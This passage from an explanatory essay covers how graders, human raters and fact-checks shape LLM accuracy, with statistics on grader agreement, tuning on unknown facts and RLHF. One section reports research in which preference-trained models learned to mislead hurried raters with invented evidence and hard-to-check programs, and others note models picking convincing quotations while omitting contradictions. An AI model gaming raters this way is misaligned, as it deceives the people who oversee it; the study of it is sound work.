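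OpenAI tested the grader it used on the ChatGPT-style prompts by having people independently judge claims the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. Someone then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans". OpenAI concluded that it could rely on the grader.

Agreement of 75% may seem too low to support that conclusion, and it would also be surprising in a random sample of ordinary claims. The grader found errors in at most about 13% of any model's claims. If people had marked no more claims as false than the grader did, the two could have disagreed on at most about 26% of claims, and would have come close to that only if they had hardly ever flagged the same claim. Disagreement of 25% therefore suggests that people flagged more claims than the grader did, that the sample contained unusually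 many suspected errors, or that people could choose other verdicts, such as "unsure". OpenAI does not publish the sample size or how it chose the claims.

### Why agreement has a ceiling

When people make mistakes, even a perfect grader will disagree with them. Suppose that people judge a share $h$ of claims correctly and the grader a share $g$, that the only verdicts are true and false, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

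$$\text{agreement}=hg+(1-h)(1-g)$$

If people are right 80% of the time and the grader 92%, this gives $0.736+0.016=0.752$, or about 75%. A perfect grader would reach only 80%, because it would disagree with people every time they were wrong. But 75% agreement is also what we'd see if the people were the more accurate side:

| Human accuracy | Grader accuracy that gives 75% agreement | How often the grader is right when they disagree |
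|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 92% | 73% |
| 85% | 86% | 51% |
| 92% | 80% | 26% |
| 100% | 75% | 0% |

The agreement rate doesn't show which of these cases holds, but an accurate inspection of the disagreements can. OpenAI was therefore right to look at them. If whoever settled the disagreements did so correctly, its finding points to one of the upper rows.

People and automated graders search the same web, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. When both make the same error, they agree, so shared errors raise the agreement rate and can't be found by inspecting disagreements. The same is true of two human checkers.

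### Who settles the disagreements

OpenAI does not say in the card who inspected the disagreements, how many they looked at or how often they agreed with the grader. Nor does it say whether they knew which verdict was the grader's, or what evidence they used. These details could change the result. For example, if inspectors saw reasons and links for the grader's verdict but not for the human's, the grader would have an advantage even when it was wrong. In the previous section's GPT-3.5 experiment, people who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim.

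The finding is plausible. In the news project described earlier, a senior fact-checker reviewed claims that specialists had accepted and an automated judge had rejected, and found a definite weakness in most of them. Further evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested DeepFact-Eval on existing sets of human-labelled claims and examined its disagreements with the labels. When people relabelled a sample of the disputed claims from one set, Factcheck-Bench, without seeing the earlier verdicts, DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy rose from 82.0% to 93.0%. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims that comes with evidence, checking the disputed verdicts against that evidence raised the estimate from 84.6% to 94.7%.

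Hiding the earlier verdicts removes one source of bias, but reviewing only the disputed claims still can't lower the checker's score, because each of those claims already counts against it. If the checker and the original annotators both accepted a false claim, the checker's verdict still counts as correct. To estimate how often this happens, a reviewer would also need to check a random sample of the claims on which they agree.

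Some disagreements come from different standards rather than mistakes. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with two human annotators, who judged largely separate samples of claims from AI search tools. GPT-5.2 missed only one of the 46 claims that the second annotator called unsupported, but flagged 12 that the first annotator had accepted. The researchers think that GPT-5.2 was applying a stricter rule about overstatement. Whether the 12 count as human errors or false alarms depends on whether an inspector accepts that rule.

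### Correcting a grader with a small human sample

A developer doesn't need a perfect grader to estimate a model's error rate, provided that it knows how the grader errs. Let $c$ be the share of false claims that the grader catches and $r$ the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. If it flags a share $p$ of all claims, the actual error rate $e$ is

$$e=\frac{p-r}{c-r}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's grader catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. Then gpt-5-thinking's actual error rate would be 3.2% rather than the reported 4.5%, and o3's would be 13.7% rather than 12.7%. The reduction from o3 to gpt-5-thinking would be 77% instead of 65%. But if gpt-5-thinking's remaining errors were harder to find and the grader caught only half of them, its actual rate would be 5.2% and the reduction 62%.

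Another method corrects the average directly, without estimating $c$ and $r$. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for combining a small set of reliable measurements with a large set of predictions. Here the grader judges all the claims and people check a random sample of them. The developer takes the grader's overall average and adds the average difference between the human and the grader's verdicts in the sample:

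$$\text{corrected error rate}=G_{\text{all}}+\left(H_{\text{sample}}-G_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

$G$ is the share of claims that the grader marks as false, among all the claims or in the sample, and $H$ is the share that people mark as false. Suppose that the grader finds 6% of 10,000 claims false. On a random 500 of these, people find 8% false and the grader finds 5%. The corrected estimate is

$$6\%+(8\%-5\%)=9\%.$$

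The estimate is higher than the 8% that people found because the grader flagged a smaller share of claims in the sample (5%) than in the whole batch (6%). This suggests that the sample happened to have a slightly lower error rate than the batch.

How much the grader adds to the human sample depends on whether it flags the same claims as people do. In the example, people flagged 40 of the 500 claims and the grader 25. The corrected estimate is 9% however much these overlap, but its margin of error changes:

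| Flagged by both | Only by people | Only by the grader | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16 | 1 | ±1.7 points |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | ±2.0 points |
| 10 | 30 | 15 | ±2.6 points |

Using only the 500 human verdicts would give an estimate of 8% ± 2.4 points. So a good grader makes the estimate more precise, but in the last row the developer would do better to ignore the grader. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe a refinement that avoids this problem by giving the grader less weight when it tracks the human verdicts poorly. They also prove that, in large samples, even the basic version is more precise than the formula with $c$ and $r$ when both use the same human labels.

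The correction assumes that people checked a random sample. If they checked only the claims that the grader had flagged, the sample would contain none of the errors the grader missed. A developer comparing two models also needs a sample from each, because the grader's errors may differ between them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student tests a plain-writing feature. The grader scores long answers higher and the feature shortens them, so at first the feature seems to have no effect. The student then labels 15 random answers with the feature and 15 without it, not knowing which are which. After correction, the results show that the feature helps.

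The method also treats the human verdicts as the truth. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls the corrected estimate provably unbiased, but this holds only relative to the human labels. Suppose the grader was right about the 5% of sampled claims it flagged, and people flagged only 3% because they missed some of the errors. The formula would then lower the estimate from 6% to 4%, moving it away from the truth. If OpenAI's grader finds more errors than the people it was tested against, correcting it with their first verdicts could have the same effect. A developer would need better human verdicts for the sample, for example from specialists who record their own judgment first and then review the grader's evidence where they disagree with it.

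## Checking the example answers used in supervised tuning

A developer can correct a biased estimate of a model's error rate afterwards if people have checked a random sample. Errors in training data are harder to undo, because the model has already learned from them.

Supervised tuning starts with a set of prompts, each paired with an example answer. In Open Assistant, a public collection of this kind, a crowd of contributors wrote both, and the prompts range from a request for a brief history of coffee to one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. Other developers have a stronger model write the answers. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the following quantity, where $x$ is the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the words of the example answer:

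$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Under this formula, the model learns to give a higher probability to each word of the example, given the prompt and the words before it. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is true. If the set included the penicillin answer from the first section, training would make "1946" more likely, just as it would have done for "1945".

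The model also learns the tone, length and layout of the examples, often more readily than their content. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) describes models tuned on ChatGPT's answers. These models wrote fluent, confident, well-structured text that human raters scored highly, but they were less accurate than ChatGPT.

One false example among thousands probably does little harm, but a larger share can do serious damage. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that tuning GPT-4o on data that was only 10% incorrect sharply lowered its performance and safety. Harmful answers increased fastest when the errors were subtle, and a rater who only reads the examples is most likely to miss subtle errors. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found that tuning on false facts can also make a model misaligned, meaning it acts against its developers' intentions. Correcting outdated knowledge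 may carry a similar risk, because the model can't distinguish a true update that contradicts what it learned earlier from a false fact.

### True statements that the model does not know

A fact-check removes false examples, but a true example can also do harm. Suppose the tuning set includes the correct title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which the model did not learn in pretraining. The model can then match the example only by memorising it. If the set contains many such examples, all of which a fact-checker would approve, the model may learn to answer questions about obscure details specifically and without hesitation, even when it doesn't know the answer.

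Several researchers had suggested this before Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested it on PaLM 2-S, a Google model that is now obsolete. They used short questions with known answers, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out which answers the model already knew, they put each question to it with ten different sets of sample questions. Each time they recorded its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

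- *Highly known*: the most likely answer was right all ten times.
- *Maybe known*: it was right some of the time.
- *Weakly known*: it was never right, but at least one sampled answer was.
- *Unknown*: all 170 answers were wrong. This group made up 36% of the questions.

Next, the researchers tuned copies of the model on equally large sets from each group, all with true answers. They tested each copy on new questions twice, first when it did best on a separate set of questions (after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and again after 50 passes.

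| Training examples | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, best point | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The overall scores are low because many of the test questions were also unknown to the model. The last column shows that after long training on true facts it hadn't known, the model missed nearly half of the questions it had reliably answered correctly before tuning.

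It learned unknown facts slowly, and most of the harm came only once it had learned them. Across training sets with different mixtures, a simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. In a set that is half unknown, learning the unknown half should therefore lower the score by about 4 points. The score actually fell from 43.0% at its best point to 38.8% after 50 passes. The model also got worse at kinds of question that were not in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are made it worse at naming founders.

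### What later studies found

Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short answers. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and found the same effect. Accuracy on facts the model had known before tuning peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned facts it had not known. Accuracy stayed high when the training set contained only known facts.

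Kaplan and colleagues conclude, however, that new facts mainly overwrite similar old ones, and they doubt that the model was learning to guess. For example, once the model has learned that an invented place called "Bergadena" is in Greece, it may put Milan there too. In another experiment, they taught the model the locations of invented places, some with names assembled from pieces of real ones and others with random identifiers. If the model were learning to guess, both kinds should do equal harm. But with a million new facts, its score on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the random identifiers.

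Their measure counts only questions that the model used to get right, so it can't show whether tuning also encourages guessing about things the model never knew. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, provide some evidence that it does. They tuned a small Qwen model on Open Assistant answers, varying how many of the factual claims were known to the model. Every training set had the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. When all the claims were known, the model refused to write 214 of 500 biographies, and 51.8% of the claims in the rest were supported. When none were known, it refused only 4, and 39.1% were supported. When half were known, 39.5% were supported, about the same as when none were, which doesn't match the steady decline that Gekhman and colleagues observed.

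Stopping training early doesn't always avoid the problem either. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), tuning on facts about new individuals damaged what the model knew about old ones before the model had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old facts into the training data only partly prevented this.

Tuning a model on specialist material may not make it more accurate on that subject. Abu Ahmad and colleagues used 2,500 scientific topics to compare models tuned on scientific publications with the general models they were built from. The median share of claims supported by a survey paper was 63.2% for the science-tuned models and 66.7% for the general ones. On a score based on web searches, the medians were 0.600 and 0.647, respectively. At least half of the reference lists from the science-tuned models contained no citation that the researchers could match to a real publication,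 yet these models worded their paragraphs slightly more confidently than the general ones.

The differences in accuracy were small, and there were exceptions, such as OpenScholar, which looks up papers before answering and did better than its base model on the web-based score. The scores also came from automated graders that agreed only modestly with human annotators. Since the models differed in both tuning method and data, the comparison can't separate the effect of unknown facts from errors in the papers or ordinary forgetting. Still, it gives developers a reason to test a specialist model instead of assuming that good sources made it more accurate.

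### Fact-checking the examples

In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of checking tuning data. They had three small models write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms, then split the texts into claims. A program kept only the claims that the matching Wikipedia page supported. For comparison, they also kept the same number of claims at random. They tuned the models on each version and tested them on new subjects.

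Tuning on checked claims rather than random ones raised the share of supported claims by 7 to 20 percentage points for all three models on all three kinds of text. In Mistral's biographies, for example, 69.5% of claims were supported after tuning on checked claims, compared with 53.4% after tuning on random ones. Because the same program checked the training data and scored the results, some of the gain may come from the models learning to write claims that this program accepts.

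The accuracy of the example answers was not the only thing that affected the results. Mistral scored only 54.9% when tuned on the Wikipedia text itself, although that text should contain fewer errors than anything the model wrote. The best result, 76.6%, came from keeping the claims classified as true from the model's internal state, even when Wikipedia did not support them. All the tuned models also wrote much less, and Mistral's biographies shrank from about 63 claims to between 10 and 13.

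A narrower test had a similar result. *SAFE* (2026), which describes a different program from the fact-checker of that name, trained models to verify steps of reasoning. Adding 5,300 examples that an automated check had flagged as unverifiable lowered the models' average accuracy by 2.6 points.

In both studies a program did the checking. Neither compared a model trained on answers that people had fact-checked with one trained on the same answers unchecked, so the benefit of human checking at this stage is an inference. If removing claims that a program can't confirm helps, removing the errors that careful people find should help too. This inference is reasonable, particularly for errors a program would miss. But even specialists working alone miss many subtle errors, so people won't necessarily produce a cleaner training set than a good program would.

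### Keeping to what the model knows

Another remedy is to take the factual answers from the model itself. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared tuning Llama-2 7B on biographies it wrote with retrieved documents and on biographies it wrote without them. The documents raised the biographies' FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. But when the tuned models wrote without documents, the one trained on the more accurate biographies scored 35.7, and the one trained on the less accurate biographies scored 37.9.

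They then applied this to 3,200 Open Assistant prompts and the much larger Llama-2 70B. They replaced the human answers with the model's own for prompts that called for facts, and kept the human answers for everything else. They also rewarded factual answers in preference training. Compared with tuning on human answers throughout, false claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5 and correct ones from 21.1 to 19.9, and the model was no worse at following instructions. On another set of factual prompts, however, the share of correct claims did not improve. People still have to write the other answers and a set of examples for the model to follow, but nobody has to check the factual answers.

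Becker and colleagues compared this method with several others on the same Open Assistant prompts. In one alternative, they asked the model five questions about each claim, with two tries at each. They kept a claim if at least two questions drew an answer that agreed with it and no more than two drew a contradiction. The table shows the results for Qwen 3 4B:

| Answers used for tuning | Claims supported, varied topics | Claims supported, biographies | Number supported, biographies | Biographies refused, of 500 |
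|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers, unchanged | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| The model's own (FLAME) | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| The model's own, checked against Wikipedia | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Human, without claims the model gave a low probability | 81.2% | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Human, without claims the model could not recall | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Using the model's own answers did not help here, perhaps because a model this small makes more mistakes for tuning to reinforce. Checking those answers helped, although part of the gain on biographies came from an extra step that asked the model for more detail. Removing claims the model couldn't recall gave the highest percentage of correct claims, but the tuned model refused to write half of the biographies and produced half as many correct claims. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test,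 most of them for creative writing. Removing low-probability claims was less effective but lost almost no correct claims.

These methods need little human work beyond spot checks of the programs that rewrite the answers, but they don't test whether a claim is true. If a model consistently gives 1946 instead of 1945 as the year of the Nobel Prize for penicillin, a recall test will keep that error in the training data, and only a fact-check will remove it. A fact-check, however, will keep the correct title of an obscure dissertation that the model has never encountered, so a developer worried about both problems needs both kinds of check.

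Developers can also change the training instead of the data. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for predictions that moved away from those of an earlier version of the model. This cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2 while still letting the model learn new ones. The model would presumably still learn false examples just as easily as true ones.

### Writing examples that admit ignorance

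Instead of removing unknown facts, a developer can keep the question and change the answer. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half unknown and replaced every unknown answer with "I don't know". At its best point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As shares of all questions, the results were:

| Training set | Right | Wrong | Declined |
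|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Unknown answers replaced | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

Wrong answers fell by more than half, but right answers also fell by about a sixth. The model's accuracy on the questions it did answer held steady after 50 passes.

Deciding which example answers should say "I don't know" takes effort, because a person can't tell from reading an example whether a particular model knows the fact. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to sort their questions this way, and a developer would have to repeat the sorting for a new model that knew different things. But a human fact-check remains useful for every later model until the facts change.

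### Checking every example or discarding bad sources

Checking every claim in a large tuning set is rarely practical, and it may not always be worthwhile. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on training data for mathematics, programming and science. Filtering out doubtful answers gave no significant improvement. In mathematics, training on answers that a GPT model had verified led to a score of 61.4, compared with 64.8 for a random selection of the same size. Choosing good question sources mattered more. On programming tests, models trained on questions from the two best sources scored 27.3, compared with 20.8 for a mixture of 16.

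This is only indirect evidence about factual errors. A worked solution with a wrong final answer may still teach a model useful steps, but an invented date teaches it nothing useful. Guha and colleagues were also choosing between sources of questions, since one model wrote all the answers. They ranked the sources by training a model on each.

For factual answers, the benefit of sampling depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set has 50,000 examples, 5,000 from each of ten sources. One source is wrong 30% of the time and the others 3%, which makes 2,850 false examples. People check 100 examples from each source:

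| Approach | Examples checked | False examples left | Sound examples lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0 | 2,850 | 0 |
| Sample, then discard the worst source | 1,000 | 1,350 | 3,500 |
| Check everything, catching 80% of errors | 50,000 | 570 | 0 |

(The last row assumes that checkers never reject a sound example.) The sample removes more than half of the errors for a fiftieth of the work, and 100 examples are enough to distinguish a source with 30% errors from one with 3%. If the same 2,850 errors were spread evenly, no source would stand out and sampling would remove none of them. In that case, the developer could have people check the riskiest claims, such as names, dates and figures on obscure subjects. The model is also least likely to have learned these claims, so even the true ones may be better left out.

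## Human ratings and fact-checks in preference training

In supervised tuning, the model imitates answers that someone could have checked beforehand. In preference training, it writes its own answers and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well.

### How a rater's choice becomes a reward

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

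1. The developer samples two or more answers to each prompt, and raters choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score $r$, and the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first:

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to maximise

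$$\text{average of } r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The KL term measures how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalises that movement. Some other methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train directly on the raters' choices but aim for the same trade-off. In all of these methods, answers are checked against a source only if the raters consult one.

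Suppose that raters compare these two answers about penicillin:

- **A:** "Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, and shared a Nobel Prize for it with Florey and Chain in 1946."
- **B:** "Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, and later shared a Nobel Prize for it with Florey and Chain."

Only A contains an error, since the prize was awarded in 1945. But A is also more specific, so suppose that people who only read the answers choose it 70% of the time. The reward model then scores A higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$. The objective above is at its maximum when

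$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\;e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}.$$

If the model started out writing A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.2, the odds after training are $(0.7/0.3)^5$, or about 69 to 1, so a 70% preference among raters becomes a 98.6% chance that the model gives the wrong year.

Now suppose that some of the raters check the date, and that those who do always choose B:

| Raters who check | Choices that favour A | How often the trained model writes A |
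|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 63% | 93.5% |
| 30% | 49% | 45.0% |
| 50% | 35% | 4.3% |

A few careful raters make little difference, because the others outvote them and training exaggerates the majority's preference. In this invented example, the majority comes to favor the careful raters' choice when about 29% of raters check the facts.

Even then, if the reward model has no information about when the prize was awarded, it may learn from pairs like this one only that answers with an exact year tend to win. That would encourage invented dates on every subject. If enough raters check, it may learn that exact years tend to lose, which would discourage true dates as well. To reward true dates and penalise false ones, the model needs information about the facts or evidence to compare the dates with.

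### Training against hurried judgments

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers harder for people to reject. In a reading task, a small model (Llama-2-7B) chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but at around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) it was too long for most people to read in that time. In a programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

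For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments. The other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models. For programming they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, since a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote a few simple tests. People then judged answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after training:

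| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong answers accepted, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All verdicts that were wrong, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All verdicts that were wrong, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

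(The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

People accepted more answers, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. The raters hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

Training seems to have removed the faults that raters look for. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented, including statistics, was more convincing. The programs became harder to follow, so people relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs now often passed those tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people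 far less often.

### A dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two serious problems with the reading task. Training cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so the model usually couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model never received the passage, so it could score an argument only on how it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

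They then repeated the general-reward experiment with full passages, a model that could read them, and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose along with the reward. When they again withheld most of the text but kept the other changes, accuracy dropped sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text was probably not the only cause of that pattern. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that training had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

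Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in practice, and that a reward model without the passage resembles a rater who has no time to read it. The criticism doesn't change their finding that raters accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, but it weakens the claim that ordinary preference training would have the same effect, or an effect of the same size.

The flawed setup does resemble one ordinary situation, though, in which someone asks about a fact that neither the model nor the reward model has learned. Training can't make the answer more accurate, but it can make the answer more convincing or teach the model to respond "I don't know", depending on which the raters prefer.

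### More accurate models, but no easier to check

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's explanation helps a rater decide if its answer is right. The rater's overall accuracy would be a misleading measure, because someone who accepted every answer from a mostly accurate model would score well.

Zhu and colleagues therefore sorted answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a rater judged it correctly without seeing the explanation. They then measured how often raters who saw the explanation were right in each group, and took the plain average:

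$$v_{\text{bal}}=\tfrac14\left(v_{\text{wrong, missed}}+v_{\text{wrong, caught}}+v_{\text{right, rejected}}+v_{\text{right, accepted}}\right)$$

The subscripts on each $v$ give the answer's correctness and the first verdict on it. For example, $v_{\text{wrong, missed}}$ covers wrong answers that raters accepted before seeing an explanation. A rater who accepts everything is never right in the first two groups and always right in the last two, so the score is 0.5, the same as for guessing. A score of 1 means raters with explanations always reach the correct verdict.

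In the human part of the study, 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics and English test judged answers to competition mathematics problems. Each saw eight answers alone and eight others with the model's explanation. They judged 83.6% correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them. About 150 judgments in each condition are too few to establish that explanations lowered accuracy, but there was no sign that they helped.

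The rest of the verdicts came from three language models: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the settings the researchers chose, the models agreed moderately with the students (kappa of about 0.5). So the following results are mainly about which errors other models can spot.

The researchers followed two open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, from pretraining through supervised tuning and preference training to release. Accuracy rose by as much as 56 percentage points, while $v_{\text{bal}}$ changed little. On grade-school mathematics, $v_{\text{bal}}$ was highest after supervised tuning and then fell. When Tulu's wrong answers had looked right without an explanation, adding one led the raters to the correct verdict 71.7% of the time after supervised tuning, but 60.2% after preference training.

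Among seven released models, the most accurate tended to have the lowest scores. This may be partly because better models fail mainly on harder questions, where errors are harder to spot however the model explains them. Sorting by the first verdict corrects for this only partly. Either way, developers face the same practical difficulty, because raters see fewer errors but are no better at recognising those that remain.

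On factual questions, having a stronger model check the individual claims in the explanations and mark any suspect ones in the text raised $v_{\text{bal}}$ by 0.026 to 0.086, depending on the model and the question set. The marks gave raters information that they could not have got from the original explanation. Rewriting the explanations more simply or formally did not reliably help, nor did making doubtful ones sound less certain.

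### The conditions raters work under

How much raters can check depends on their time, knowledge and instructions, and companies publish little about these. Most of the evidence comes from contractors who spoke to journalists and from leaked documents.

Alba (2023) reported in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* that workers could have as little as three minutes to review an answer, the same limit as in the reading experiment. Workers said they assessed answers about medication doses and state laws without expertise in either. Under the guidelines, they had to look for misleading content "based on your current knowledge or quick web search" but did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check".

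One example in the guidelines was an answer about Michael Jackson that dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines called the error minor for someone asking who Jackson was. That is a reasonable view of the answer's usefulness, but if raters apply it consistently, a wrong date lowers an answer's rating very little, and training does little to discourage such errors.

Google told Alba that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities instead. It said that such ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and that it had other ways of improving accuracy, so it is uncertain how much these ratings influenced training. Google also said that its suppliers, as the employers, set the working conditions.

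Around the same time, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, raters had between 60 seconds and several minutes to choose the better of two chatbot answers. Some told Insider, which first reported this, that they were guessing because they had no time to research technical subjects. People rating Gemini, Google's successor to Bard, were previously told to skip tasks for which they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or mathematics, according to Android Authority's summary of a TechCrunch report. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that new instructions had replaced this rule, and that raters could no longer skip a task because it needed specialist knowledge.

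In September 2025, Gemini raters told The Guardian about similar pressure, in a report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One rater employed through the contractor GlobalLogic had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. According to the report, the time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words was also cut from 30 minutes to 15. People in the later round of the study by Jain and colleagues, described earlier, checked about 13 sentences an hour. At that pace, a rater could check about three sentences in 15 minutes, but 500 words usually contain more than twenty.

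OpenAI also uses people to judge real conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, describes hundreds of contractors who read a ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and rate and critique several responses. Under their guide, responses should give "helpful and accurate assistance" in a clear, natural and appropriately warm style. OpenAI told Cox that it filters out personal information before contractors see the prompts, but acknowledged that some gets through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

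Some raters may use AI to make their judgments. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, summarises a 404 Media report that OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their training work. If a rater asks a chatbot which answer is better, the developer gets a model's judgment instead of the human one it paid for, and usually won't know which model was used or whether that model searched for evidence.

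These accounts show that some companies have asked people to judge accuracy in far less time than a fact-check takes. They come from a few workers and projects, so they can't establish what the typical rater does.

### Showing raters the evidence

One remedy is to have the model supply evidence that raters can check quickly. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, collected quotations while browsing and cited them in its answers. Raters comparing answers could use the quotations to judge accuracy without doing their own research. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) also backed its answers with quotations, and raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. Raters found 80% of its answers to a set of factual questions satisfactory, or 90% when it declined the third of questions where its confidence was lowest.

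Both models are long obsolete, but the method has a lasting limitation. It measures whether an answer is faithful to a quotation the model selected. GopherCite's developers pointed out that a claim can have a supporting quotation and still be false, as with an advertising slogan quoted from the advertiser's website. A model trained this way can also learn to select passages that raters find convincing and leave out contradictory ones, which raters would have to search elsewhere to find.

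Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, had people check answers to questions from Tencent's search engine. Each answer came with supporting documents. One annotator marked whether each sentence was faithful to the documents. A second, who was encouraged to search the web and consult reference works, judged whether the sentence was correct and wrote a short reason. The researchers then trained a reward model to go through the same steps.

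Their example of why the two questions differ is the claim that George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949. A document that correctly gives 1949 as the year of publication seems to support the claim, but Orwell wrote the novel in 1948. A rater who has only the document could easily accept the claim.

Ma and colleagues report that using this reward model in training made answers up to 30.3% more correct and up to 35% more useful. But the reward model was still poor at finding wrong sentences, with an F1 score of 0.345, compared with 0.256 for a reward model trained on one score per answer. F1 combines the share of wrong sentences that the model flags with the share of its flags that are right, and is never lower than the smaller of the two. So at least one of these shares was at most 34.5%.

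Errors were also rare, since about 87% of the answers in the dataset were labelled correct. Further training that rewarded the reward model only for correct labels made it worse at finding wrong sentences. It improved only when the researchers added an extra reward for finding errors and a penalty for missing them. A developer can therefore pay for careful human checks and still end up with a reward model that labels nearly everything correct.

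### Rewarding answers that pass a fact-check

People can't check every answer during training because the model keeps writing new ones, so several developers have used automated fact-checkers to provide the reward. An obvious reward, claim precision (the share of claims that the evidence supports), gives partial credit to answers with errors. A model can also raise this score just by adding true details, as the ambulance example showed.

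Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, removed this partial credit. Their program retrieves passages from web pages saved in advance and has a language model compare them with the whole answer. The reward is

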